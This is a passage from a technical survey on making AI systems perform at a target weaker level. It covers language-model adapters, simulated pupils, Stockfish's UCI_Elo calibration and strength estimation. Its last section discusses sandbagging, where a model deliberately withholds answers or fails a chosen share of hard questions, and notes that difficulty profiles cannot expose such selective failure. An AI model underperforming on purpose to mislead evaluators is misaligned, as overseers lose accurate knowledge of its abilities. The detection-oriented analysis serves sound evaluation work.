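On tool calls, the adapter gave a more natural result. Its scores were further from their targets, by 7 points on average for the four-billion-parameter model and 8 for a nine-billion-parameter one. But its errors resembled the weak reference's, with a divergence of 0.09 in the most detailed comparison. Among its faulty arguments, 95 percent had a wrong value and 5 percent were missing, compared with 89 and 11 percent for the reference. Gan and colleagues judged that the adapter also reproduced the difficulty profile.

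The errors in tool calls may look more natural because an adapter can't spoil a tool call just by making one letter more likely. But the tool-call format also differs from multiple choice in source, length and grading, so the study can't isolate the cause. Nearly all the faulty arguments in both systems had a wrong value, so the two lists would look similar even if the wrong values themselves were quite different.

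The favourable result comes only from the Qwen family. Gan and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 60.5 percent of the tool calls right, using the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B as the teacher, which gets only 5.4 percent right. The lightest setting they tried lowered the 8B model's score to 11.6 percent, and 90 percent of its errors were calls to the wrong tool, compared with 68 percent for the teacher. The teacher's score is so close to zero that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

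The code results were harder to interpret because the score rose slightly at low settings before it fell, and many programs hit the length limit. Doubling the limit did not fix this on a separate code benchmark, because the model often failed to stop. Some of the drop there comes from unfinished answers, as it does at high temperatures. Even if every unfinished program is counted as correct, the adapter lowered the code score by at least 14 points.

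### Using the setting on another test

Gan and colleagues took the setting that gave 60 percent of the original score on their reasoning questions and applied it unchanged to public benchmarks. The model scored 17.4 points above the target on a function-calling benchmark and 11.1 points above it on a programming benchmark, so the average miss was 14.2 points. They excluded two other benchmarks, one because the original model's answers were often cut off and one because the setting fell outside the range they had measured on it.

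We should expect some error of this kind if part of the damage is specific to lettered answers. An adapter that lowers a multiple-choice score by favouring D does not have that effect when the model writes a program or a function call, so the same setting removes less of the score on those tasks.

Settings don't carry over between models either. *Persona Dosing* (2026) describes a dial for character traits that adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity. A sycophancy score of 40 required a strength of 0.38 on a Llama model, 1.11 on a Qwen model and 0.30 on a Gemma model. After further training of the Qwen model, the strength required for a score of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. A percentage on such a dial therefore applies only to one version of one model on one test. Gan and colleagues did not recalibrate the adapter for each public benchmark, which might have removed much of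 the 14-point error.

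## Making a language model answer like a learner

A pupil who has not learned to borrow may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. She gets 63 for 182 − 125 (the right answer is 57) and 134 for 264 − 138 (the right answer is 126), but she gets 187 − 125 right because no column needs borrowing. To answer as she does, a language model has to act as if it doesn't know how to borrow, but keep everything else she knows. It must use her wrong method whenever a problem needs borrowing and answer correctly otherwise, so making random errors at the same rate is not enough.

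Giving a language model an age or a school year, as in "answer like a ten-year-old", doesn't specify what the learner knows. The model has to work out what a ten-year-old doesn't know, recognise which questions depend on that knowledge, and find the answer a child would give without it. That takes more ability than answering correctly. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards valid student simulation with large language models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the underlying conflict, in which a broadly capable model has to imitate someone who knows only part of the subject and makes unrealistic errors as a result. Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, summarise that paper as arguing that a valid simulation has to state explicitly what the simulated learner knows.

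Researchers have often not checked how realistic their simulated learners are. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, cite a review of studies from 2010 to 2019, before the current language models. Almost half of those studies reported no formal validation.

### A reading test for simulated ten-year-olds

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared prompted models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils read short texts and answered up to 750 questions between them, nearly all multiple-choice or true-or-false. The researchers split the classes into two halves and used one half, with 1,198 pupils and a mean score of 0.687, as the target for the simulated pupils to match. For each pupil in this half, a model answered the same questions. The prompt told it to answer as a typical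 Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11 who might not always be right.

The table compares the results with the target half by distance and correlation. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of individual scores. The correlation shows whether the questions that real pupils found hard were also hard for the simulated pupils.

| | Mean score | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
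| The other half of the pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Six prompted models | 0.956–0.985 | 0.634–0.773 | 0.241–0.326 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 | 0.409 |

The newer and larger models matched the pupils less closely. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 0.985 and the lighter Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 0.972. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference in the two models Balog and Bakken tested.

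Random guessing came closer to the pupils' results than any model on both measures, even though its mean score was slightly further from theirs. Guessers' scores vary a good deal, so they overlap with the pupils' scores more than scores clustered narrowly near 100 percent do. Guessers can reach a correlation of about 0.4 without reading the text, probably because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right, fewer of those with more options, and very few of those that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes, which pupils also found hardest.

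### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's own method restricts the information the model has when it answers. The model first reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. The software then removes the text, and the model answers using only those facts. In one version, the model notes four facts before it sees any question, like a pupil who reads the text once. In the other, it sees the question first and notes two facts that seem relevant. The researchers based these numbers on psychological estimates of how much people can hold in mind, not on the pupils' scores.

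They also tried two simpler ways of lowering the score. One told the model that it was a below-average reader who gets 65 to 70 percent of questions right. The other spoiled correct answers at random until the mean matched the pupils'. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Gap in mean score | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.279 | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 0.277 | 0.661 | 0.220 |
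| Answers spoiled at random | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.216 |
| Four facts, question unseen | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Two facts, question seen | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.455 |

With a memory limit of four facts, the model's scores are much closer to the pupils' than with an ordinary prompt. But random spoiling brings the distribution almost as close, and the same is true for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, with distances of 0.093 for spoiling and 0.086 for four facts. The memory limit's advantage is clearer in matching which questions the pupils find hard, especially by rank correlation (0.297 against 0.065 for spoiling). But the four-fact version still matches the pupils' difficulties less closely than random guessing does. The two-fact version matches them slightly better than guessing, but its mean score is still too high, at about 0.92.

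A likely reason is that the four-fact version fails when a question is about something it didn't write down, whether or not children find that question hard. Its notes are also accurate, whereas a child may misremember the text or miss its point. Having software pick four facts at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as letting the model choose, so the number of facts retained seems to matter more than which ones they are. The simulated pupils also have the same memory limit and instructions, so they differ only by chance and in the questions they received, while a real class includes strong and weak readers.

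### When feedback should change an answer

A simulated pupil also needs to respond to tutoring as a real pupil would. Suppose the tutor tells the girl who wrote 63 that she can't swap the digits in a column and has to borrow a ten. If she understands, she should correct her answer to 57. She has no reason to arrive at that answer if the tutor only says that 63 is wrong, or warns her about a mistake she didn't make, such as forgetting to reduce the next column after borrowing.

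Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a test of misconception faithfulness. They gave seven language models a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, told them to play that pupil, and then supplied one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, or said only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after each kind, its selective flip score is

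F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A pupil who corrects herself only after the right explanation scores 1, and one who reacts in the same way to everything scores 0. Four of the models did as follows on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Right misconception | Wrong misconception | "That's wrong" | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
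| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Across all seven models, two sets of problems and two prompts, the score never exceeded 0.14. One prompt explicitly asked the model to consider whether the feedback applied to its reasoning, but this hardly helped. Models that could solve the problem unaided corrected themselves after almost any feedback. They usually worked through a plausible explanation that mentioned the feedback and ended at the right answer, and rarely just agreed with the tutor. This could easily convince a trainee teacher that their mistaken explanation had worked.

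The prompt did not tell the models which misconception caused the wrong answer, so they may have failed partly because they did not know which misconception to maintain. To check this, Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models could identify the misconception, since they gave coherent explanations that fitted it, but they abandoned it as soon as they received feedback.

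Training helped much more than prompting. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples, written by another model, of pupils who changed their answers only after the right explanation. This raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on arithmetic and 0.250 on multiple-choice mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning, with a reward proportional on average to the selective flip score, raised scores further in most cases. Some of the improvement carried over to the problem set not used in training.

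However, the researchers defined the ideal reaction themselves rather than taking it from records of pupils. A real pupil who hears that her answer is wrong may notice a careless slip or guess that she should have borrowed. A simulated pupil with a perfect score would never do either, so a very high score could be as unrealistic as a low one.

### Describing the errors to make

One remedy is to give the model details about students' errors that the phrase "a beginner" leaves out. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by MacNeil and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not produce a plausible mix of programming bugs without guidance, but could when the prompt described common errors and how often students make them. This requires already knowing those frequencies, and the model may still make the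 errors on different kinds of problems than students do.

Keramati and colleagues tested what models do without such a list. They asked five models to write faulty solutions to 37 introductory Java exercises. Each program had to compile and contain exactly one logical error that a student might plausibly make. For each generated program, the researchers counted the structural changes needed to turn it into the most similar of about 74,000 different faulty programs that students had submitted.

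The lowest averages, about 16 changes, came from Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 when they criticised and revised their own programs. GPT-5 averaged between 81 and 101, depending on the prompt. A small distance shows that at least one student wrote a similar program, but not that the error is common. Distances were also larger on exercises where students struggled more. Models may imitate students less well on those exercises, but longer programs also leave more room for differences, and the measure doesn't correct for length.

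Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing their source. They took 83.7 percent of Claude's programs for students' work. The study doesn't report how often they said the same of the students' programs, so it is unclear whether they could tell the two apart or would have labeled most programs as students' work regardless of who wrote them. They rated Claude's errors as more plausible than the students' own (4.27 versus 3.78 out of 5).

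The types of error explain this odd result.

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off by one, or a missed edge case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Infinite loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

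The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two columns is about 0.13, roughly ten times what chance would produce in samples of this size. Claude wrote tidy programs with a single textbook mistake, and mistakes that looked like one recognisable misconception scored higher on the readers' scale. Some of the difference comes from the instructions, which ruled out programs with several errors. But a tutor trained on Claude's programs would get little practice with the muddled attempts that make up more than a quarter of the students' work.

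### Blending a strong model with one trained to err

Instead of describing errors in a prompt, a designer can train a small model to make them and mix it with a stronger one. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, had GPT-4o write wrong solutions of two kinds, some based on a misunderstood concept and others on a badly executed procedure. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on these solutions. When the blended system writes an answer, it combines the two models' logits for each possible next token:

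z = (1 − p) · z_weak + p · z_strong.

The dial is p. At 0 the system is the error-prone model and at 1 it is the strong one.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and consider a hard and an easy question. On the hard one, the strong model prefers the right answer by 4 logits and the weak model prefers the wrong one by 2. On the easy one, both prefer the right answer, by 6 and 1 logits. The blend then answers correctly this often:

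| p | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% |

As p falls, the system starts to fail on the hard question much sooner than on the easy one, whereas spoiling answers at random would affect both equally. The blend's wrong answers also depend on the content of the question, provided that the weak model's do. By contrast, the adapter that Gan and colleagues trained mostly shifted answers towards one letter.

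Liu and colleagues give a proof meant to show that p controls ability smoothly, but they state its result backwards. They write that the divergence from the strong model increases with p, though by their own formula it decreases, reaching zero at p = 1, as the method requires. Moving closer to the strong model also doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test, so ability at each setting still has to be measured. In their experiments, higher levels of ability did score better, whether they set up three, five or seven levels. When they instead used prompts that described each level, lower levels sometimes outscored higher ones. When the prompts listed what the pupil knew, the lowest level scored best, perhaps because long lists distracted the model from the question.

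The evidence for realism is more mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from the teaching site Eedi, the average scores of the blended pupils correlated at 0.43 with the questions' real difficulty, compared with 0.38 for prompted levels and 0.31 for a model with a fixed prompt. On one of two sets of science questions, prompted levels did better than the blend (0.27 against 0.22). Liu and colleagues also compared the wording of the simulated science answers with that of pupils' answers. Training the weak model to make errors improved the match on one measure of similarity, but an untrained small model did slightly better on another. Adding noise to the strong model did clearly worse on the first measure.

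None of this shows whether the blend makes the same mistakes as pupils. The Eedi records include the option each pupil chose, so the researchers could have compared the pupils' wrong answers with the blend's, but they used the records only to predict difficulty. GPT-4o also generated the errors in the training data, and these may differ from the mistakes pupils make.

### Training on learners' records

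In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on the answers of real learners. Because one learner leaves too few records to train a model, they first trained a shared model for each subject on the records of 100 or 200 people, then adapted a copy to each individual. The adaptation used 1,000 records per person for chess, but only 153 for mathematics and 73 for English as a foreign language.

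The evaluation covered 60 individual simulators, 30 for chess, 15 for mathematics and 15 for English. Fidelity measures how well a simulator reproduces its learner's own answers. In chess this means choosing the same move, in mathematics choosing the same option out of four, and in English writing an essay with a similar rate and mix of errors. Responsiveness measures how often a simulator reaches the corrected answer after guidance from a tutor. The comparison model is Maia-2 for chess and the untrained version of the same small model for mathematics and English.

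| | Chess | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Fidelity: GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
| Fidelity: comparison model | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.492 |
| Responsiveness: StudentSim | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |
| Responsiveness: GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |
| Responsiveness: comparison model | 0.272 | 0.020 | 0.613 |

The chess result is the strongest evidence that a person's records help predict what that person will do. The only information Maia-2 receives about a player is their rating, so in any given position it predicts the same move for everyone at that level. Yang and colleagues show one position in which three players chose different moves. The simulators predicted all three, while Maia-2 predicted the most popular move each time. In mathematics, the simulators lead GPT-5.4 by less than three points on about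 990 answers, and chance could explain much of that lead.

Responsiveness measures something different from misconception faithfulness, because the tutor's guidance in this test always addresses the learner's actual mistake and the main results include no comparison with irrelevant guidance. A model that corrected itself after any feedback would score well here and close to zero on Do and colleagues' test. In the chess and mathematics records, a language model wrote the tutor's guidance, and the "corrected" answer is the engine's best move or the answer key, not what the learner did next. StudentSim therefore learned real people's mistakes, but in these two subjects it learned an idealised pupil's response to guidance, and few chess players would find the engine's move nine times in ten after a hint.

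This may not matter if the purpose is to train a tutor. Yang and colleagues used their shared chess model as a practice pupil for an AI tutor, which earned a reward when the pupil's move improved. Chess players found no misleading factual error in 90.5 percent of this tutor's explanations, compared with 71.6 percent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil and 75.7 percent for a tutor without this training. But the first tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, and the second's did not. The result therefore supports the training setup as a whole, but doesn't show how much the more realistic pupil contributed.

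### Graded ability from prompts alone

Some studies do find that language models can show different levels of ability without any training. Krishnan and Savelka credit Park and colleagues (2024) with showing this in work on estimating how hard questions are. Krishnan and Savelka's own system also relies on prompts. They sorted pupils on Eedi into five groups by which questions they got right, and had a language model describe each group from the questions its pupils did unusually well or badly on. One group, for example, could reason about what happens when you divide by a fraction but couldn't carry out the division.

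A second model then estimated, for each question and each description, what share of pupils fitting that description would choose each option. A regression predicted each question's difficulty from these estimates and the question's topic, and explained 69 percent of the variation in difficulty. An earlier method had explained 53 percent on a smaller selection of questions.

Here the model forecasts what pupils will do, so it can use all its knowledge and never has to imitate someone who doesn't know the solution. The measure is also easier to do well on, because a regression corrects any consistent exaggeration of the pupils' ability. Suppose pupils get three questions right 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time, and the model estimates 95, 90 and 85 percent. Its estimates average 90 percent when the true average is 60. But multiplying each estimate by four and subtracting 300 gives exactly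 the right figures, so the estimates count as a perfect prediction of difficulty. Balog and Bakken compared the scores themselves, so the same exaggeration would count as a failure there.

Krishnan and Savelka's descriptions also came from real answer records and named particular strengths and weaknesses, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues ask for than a school year is. It is unclear how much the descriptions contributed, because Krishnan and Savelka don't report how the same model would do without them.

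The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. The instruction to get 65 to 70 percent of the reading questions right had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, but it brought Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite within about 7 points of the pupils' mean score. The distance between Gemini's score distribution and the pupils' fell from 0.713 to 0.106. The correlation between how difficult the questions were for Gemini and for the pupils rose from 0.290 to 0.340, slightly above the 0.304 it reached with the four-fact memory limit. With a suitable model, a prompt can therefore work nearly as well as a more elaborate method.

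## Calibrating the setting to the target strength

After choosing a method, a designer still has to find the setting that gives the target strength. This requires a scale of strength, an opponent or set of questions whose place on that scale is known, and measurements at several settings.

### From match scores to a setting

Suppose the target rating is 1550, and the designer has an anchor opponent rated 1500. The engine has an adjustable noise setting, and more noise should make it weaker. It plays 200 games against the anchor at each of five noise settings, with no draws. The designer uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a rating difference, then adds that difference to 1500 to estimate the engine's rating at that setting.

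| Noise | Score against the anchor | Rating | Rating on a falling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 1700 | 1700 |
| 20 | 64% | 1600 | 1600 |
| 30 | 46% | 1472 | 1479 |
| 40 | 48% | 1486 | 1479 |
| 50 | 36% | 1400 | 1400 |

The engine seems slightly stronger at 40 than at 30, but the difference is only four wins and is probably due to chance. The designer therefore fits a curve that never rises. The simplest way is to average neighbouring results that are in the wrong order, which puts both settings at 1479. The target lies about two fifths of the way from 1600 down to 1479, so a straight line between those points gives a setting of about 24.

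This assumes that more noise never makes the system stronger. That can be false for some dials. Gan and colleagues' adapter, for example, slightly raised the code score before lowering it. If a reversal persists after many more games, the designer should treat it as real and avoid that part of the dial.

At a setting of 24, the engine should score 57 percent against the anchor. The designer checks this with new games, because the setting may have come close to the target in the old games by luck. Gan and colleagues took the same precaution with test questions, fitting on one half and checking on the other.

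The 64 percent score at a setting of 20 shows how much luck can matter. Its standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 200) = 0.034,

so the 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 57.3 to 70.7 percent. In Elo terms, the engine leads the anchor by 100 points, with an interval from 51 to 153, or roughly ±50. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. With 800 games it runs from 75 to 126. An interval of ±10 would take about 5,000 games.

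Draws reduce the uncertainty. If the engine scored its 64 percent with 44 percent wins and 40 percent draws, 200 games would give an interval of about ±38. None of these figures includes uncertainty about the anchor's rating, and any error in that rating would shift every result by the same amount.

### How UCI_Elo got its numbers

UCI_Elo is the option through which a user asks Stockfish for a rating, and its history follows this procedure fairly closely. The jump of about 143 points between skill levels 10 and 11 left no setting for a target between them until July 2019, when the developer Joost VandeVondele introduced fractional levels. The engine rounded a fraction up or down at random, so that a setting of 10.25 used level 11 a quarter of the time. In tests that Next Chess Move records, versions at intermediate levels played level 10 over 10,000 games:

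| Level | Lead over level 10 |
|---|---|
| 10.25 | 24 ± 6 |
| 10.5 | 68 ± 6 |
| 10.75 | 99 ± 6 |
| 11 | 144 ± 7 |

Two weeks later, VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, introduced UCI_Elo, which converts a requested rating into a fractional level. The engine's code uses the curve

rating = 1346.6 + 143.4 · L^0.806,

where L is the level. It gives 1347 at level 0 and 2264 at level 10. It also puts level 11 only 73 points above level 10, about half the gap in the direct match. The match used a shorter time control, and a smooth curve evens out irregular steps, so a designer who needs one particular level should measure it directly.

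VandeVondele checked the conversion in a tournament with 17 requested ratings from 1375 to 2837. Each version had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The measured ratings differed from the requested ones by 17 points on average and by 45 at most. The versions set to 2471 and 2562 missed by 44 and 43 points, more than their error bars of 38 and 39, although VandeVondele reports that every miss was within its error bar. Chance could easily produce two such misses among 17.

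The anchor for the rating scale was less reliable than the fit. VandeVondele set an engine called goldfish at 2000, its approximate rating on one of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rank engines by their games against each other. A second engine, sungorus, rated 205 points above goldfish in the tournament but 300 points above it on CCRL. If VandeVondele had anchored the scale to sungorus instead, every rating would have been about 95 points higher. He described the result as mostly about internal consistency, and the rating differences between settings are more trustworthy than the absolute ratings.

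A later change may have undone part of the smoothing. xefoci7612 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211031-2143*, removed the random rounding as unnecessary. In the resulting code, Stockfish picks its move at a depth set only by the whole-number part of the level. The curve converts a requested rating of 2330 to level 10.9 and 2340 to level 11.04, so Stockfish picks its move one ply deeper for the second. Much of the old jump has probably returned at such points, though the record of the change includes no measurements.

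Stockfish's UCI_Elo option has a minimum rating because it can't make the engine weaker than skill level 0, according to a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?* A designer who needs a weaker player has to add another method, as some variants of Stockfish do.

Other engines' ratings are often based on less evidence. Peeler (2023), in *Implementing UCI_LimitStrength / UCI_Elo*, planned to find noise settings for the engine Pedantic by trial and error, assign Elo ratings to them and interpolate. In *UCI_Elo*, an exchange with Ferdy, Althoff wrote that the scale of his engine, CT800, wasn't really calibrated to anything. He had started from the engine's score of about 2100 on its own small computer, and the scale seemed to work well enough for weaker players to have fun.

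### What breaks a calibration

A calibration applies to one version of the engine, so the same requested rating can produce a player of different strength after an update. Stockfish announced a new calibration of UCI_Elo with version 16. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* gives the calibration's time control as two minutes per game plus one second per move, and its range as 1320 to 3190.

An engine's rating also depends on its pool of opponents and the time control. Kominek (2026) explains in *Real engine ELO* that CCRL's lists for fast and slower games are two unconnected pools. Another participant had noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on one list and 3600 on the other. Kominek replied that each list can rank its own members correctly, and that fast games magnify the differences between engines. Stockfish's documentation adds that comparing pools is especially difficult when some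 include weaker engines of other kinds.

The starting positions also change the measured gap. In the documentation's example, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is clearly better, but its score of 58.5 percent implies a lead of only 60 points. Openings that give one side an advantage produce fewer draws and larger gaps between the same two engines.

A change of computer also breaks the calibration if the engine's limit is time instead of a number of positions.

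None of these scales is a human rating scale. According to the documentation, it is almost impossible to rate full-strength Stockfish against people, because a person would have to win or draw at least a few games. Once the engine is weak enough for that to happen, a designer can calibrate it directly against rated human players.

Test questions, rather than opponents, measure a language model's strength, and changing the test can make the calibration as inaccurate as changing the pool of opponents can. Gan and colleagues' setting missed its target by 14.2 points on average when they moved it to two public benchmarks.

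### Ten openings at three settings

In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) used UCI_Elo far from the conditions under which it was calibrated to study whether the best chess opening depends on the players' strength. Stockfish 15.1 played itself at requested ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500, though the lowest setting ran at 1350, this version's minimum. Games started from one of ten first moves for White or one of ten replies to 1.e4. The engine played 290 games per opening at each setting, 17,400 in all, with ten milliseconds per move on a shared server.

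Statistical tests found no reliable evidence that the differences between openings depended on strength (p = 0.31 for White and 0.84 for Black). White's most successful first move was 1.e4 at the lowest setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest, and Black's best reply also changed. But of the six leading moves, one for each color at each setting, two were ahead by a single game. The tests could still have missed a real effect. If one opening had gained 12 percentage points at the highest setting, the main test would have detected it only about 39 percent of the time.

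The rankings were unstable. If the openings' true winning rates vary with a standard deviation of three points, the leader after 290 games is the best of the ten only 44 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 5,000 games per opening. In the first set of games, 1.d3 won 40.0 percent and the other moves 46.9 percent. In new games, the gap shrank to 2.6 points (37.4 against 40.0 percent), which could easily be chance. Designers face the same problem when they compare many settings and keep the one that looks best.

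To check the settings, Flick and colleagues had them play each other:

| Match | Games | Stronger setting's score | Implied gap | Nominal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 against lowest | 200 | 100% | No finite estimate | 650 |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 93.8% | 470 (401 to 577) | 500 |
| 2500 against lowest | 400 | 93.9% | 474 (417 to 555) | 1,150 |

These results can't all fit on one Elo scale. Winning 200 games out of 200 implies a lead of at least about 700 Elo points, so the 2500 setting should lead the lowest by nearly 1,200 and drop less than one game point in 400 games. It lost 18 and drew 13. All 18 losses ended in checkmate, after 155 plies on average. Flick and colleagues suggest that the engine's random choice of moves may hurt its play more in long games, but they can't confirm this from their data. The one-sided scores also leave wide intervals, which is a good reason to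 choose anchors close to the target strength.

The settings also behaved differently when the researchers reran the experiment on a faster laptop with a newly written program to manage the games. Draws at the lowest setting rose from 1.1 to 18.8 percent. Because both the computer and the program had changed, the rerun can't show which caused the increase.

In a later experiment, Flick and colleagues used Stockfish 19 with a limit of 3,000 positions per move. Black, set to 2000, scored 64.6 percent against White at 1800 and 47.0 percent against White at 2000. By the Elo formula, raising White's setting by 200 points increased its strength by about 125 points.

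The researchers therefore treat 1320, 2000 and 2500 as labels that rank three settings by strength. Each setting beat the ones below it, which is all their comparison of openings requires. They do not treat the labels as human ratings, because the engine ran with far less time than in its calibration, the gaps between settings were inconsistent, and a weakened engine doesn't make human errors. The study gives a player rated 2000 no reason to prefer one opening to another.

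### Estimating strength from the moves

A match result reduces dozens of moves to one win, draw or loss, so it uses very little of what happens in a game. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) estimates a player's rank from the moves themselves. It combines the average score from Chen and colleagues' strength estimator with two other kinds of evidence.

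One kind of evidence is how likely the player's moves would be for people at various levels, according to networks trained to imitate those levels. If a network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.01, or about 0.22. A network for a much weaker level can be the most informative. The networks for 5 and 7 dan gave the moves of 8 and 9 dan players almost the same probability, but those for 2 kyu and 1 dan gave the 9 dan players' moves clearly lower probabilities. The other kind of evidence is how much each move loses, as estimated by a strong program. It added very little, perhaps because losses vary so much from game to game.

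The method identified the correct rank out of 11 Go ranks 80 percent of the time with 10 games and 92 percent with 20. On the same test, Chen and colleagues' estimator alone was right 71 and 84 percent of the time. Each set of games came from many players of the same rank, so individual habits averaged out. When all the games came from one player, accuracy in Go was 61 percent with 10 games and 63 percent with 15, though the estimate was within one rank 96 to 97 percent of the time.

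Counting wins and losses can do about as well with surprisingly few games. In chess, Kuboki and colleagues sorted players into bands of 200 rating points. The last column below is calculated with the Elo formula. It assumes that a player's rating could be anywhere in a band, that the player faces equally strong opponents with known ratings, and that there are no draws.

| Games by one player | Right band, from the moves | Right band, from results |
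|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 41% |
| 10 | 57% | 57% |
| 15 | 60% | 63% |

With only a few games, a player's moves are more informative about their strength than the results. Extra games then improve the move-based estimate less, because they repeat the same player's habits, while each new result keeps reducing the error of the results-based estimate. This comparison assumes closely matched opponents and no draws. Real opponents are rarely so closely matched, which favours using moves, but draws would favour using results.

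Estimating a player's strength from their moves is therefore most useful when there are only a few games, when the opponents' ratings are unknown, or when the player has won or lost every game and the Elo formula gives no finite rating. A program could use this method to choose a suitable setting for a new human opponent after a handful of games.

Kuboki and colleagues' method is less suitable for calibrating the weakened engine because they trained and tested it on people. An engine that mixes expert moves with absurd ones may get an average score that matches some human rank without playing at that strength. An engine can also easily play thousands of games, so its designer has little need to limit the number.

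## Telling realistic weakness from random or feigned weakness

A system can reach its target strength by failing at random, by following a crude rule such as always answering D, or by working out the right answer and withholding it. To check whether its weakness looks realistic, a tester can match its strength to that of a weaker reference system, compare the two systems' difficulty profiles and error distributions, reorder or reword the questions, and ask human judges. An auditor who suspects an unknown model of sandbagging can use the same tests, but often doesn't know which weaker system the model should resemble.

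Matching strength comes first because strength affects everything the later tests measure. In the earlier item-response example, a pupil with an ability of 0 gets 88, 50 and 12 percent of the easy, medium and hard questions right, and a slightly better pupil with an ability of 0.5 gets 95, 73 and 27 percent. Both are ordinary pupils, but a tester who used one as the reference for the other would find a mismatch at every level of difficulty. Strength also affects the kinds of error. Among the physics students in Botswana, those with higher scores were more likely to choose the documented misconception when they got a question wrong.

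### How many questions it takes to compare profiles

Suppose that the weak reference gets 90, 60 and 30 percent of easy, medium and hard questions right, and the weakened system gets 60 percent at every level. With equal numbers of each, both score 60 percent overall. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy is 60 points for the reference and zero for the weakened system. If each answers n questions per level, the standard error of the difference between these two gaps is

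√((0.09 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24)/n) = √(0.78/n),

where each number is an accuracy multiplied by one minus itself. With ten questions per level, the standard error is 0.28. The difference of 0.6 is then barely two standard errors, and a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect it only 57 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 17 questions per level, or 51 in total.

Smaller differences take many more questions to detect. The middle row uses the profiles Gan and colleagues measured for their weak reference and their weakened model.

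| Profiles to tell apart (easy/medium/hard) | Questions per level |
|---|---|
| 90/60/30 and 60/60/60 | 17 |
| 83/87/15 and 78/80/41 | 55 |
| 70/60/50 and 60/60/60 | 184 |

Showing that two systems are equally strong can take more questions than showing that they have different profiles. With the 51 questions in the first example, the difference between the total scores is uncertain by about 18 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 650 questions.

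A profile shows how often a system fails at each level, but not which wrong answers it gives. It also can't expose a system that recognises hard questions and deliberately fails the right number of them.

### Answer patterns that don't fit the score

Person-fit statistics apply a similar idea to a single respondent. They flag a pattern of right and wrong answers that would be improbable for someone with that total score. For each question, the tester takes the probability that a typical respondent of the same ability would do what this one did, whether that was to succeed or to fail. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is L, and the statistic is

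Z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L).

A value near zero is normal, and a very negative one means the respondent gave many unlikely answers, such as wrong answers to easy questions and right answers to hard ones.

Suppose that a typical respondent has the 90/60/30 profile, and that three others each get 18 out of 30 questions right.

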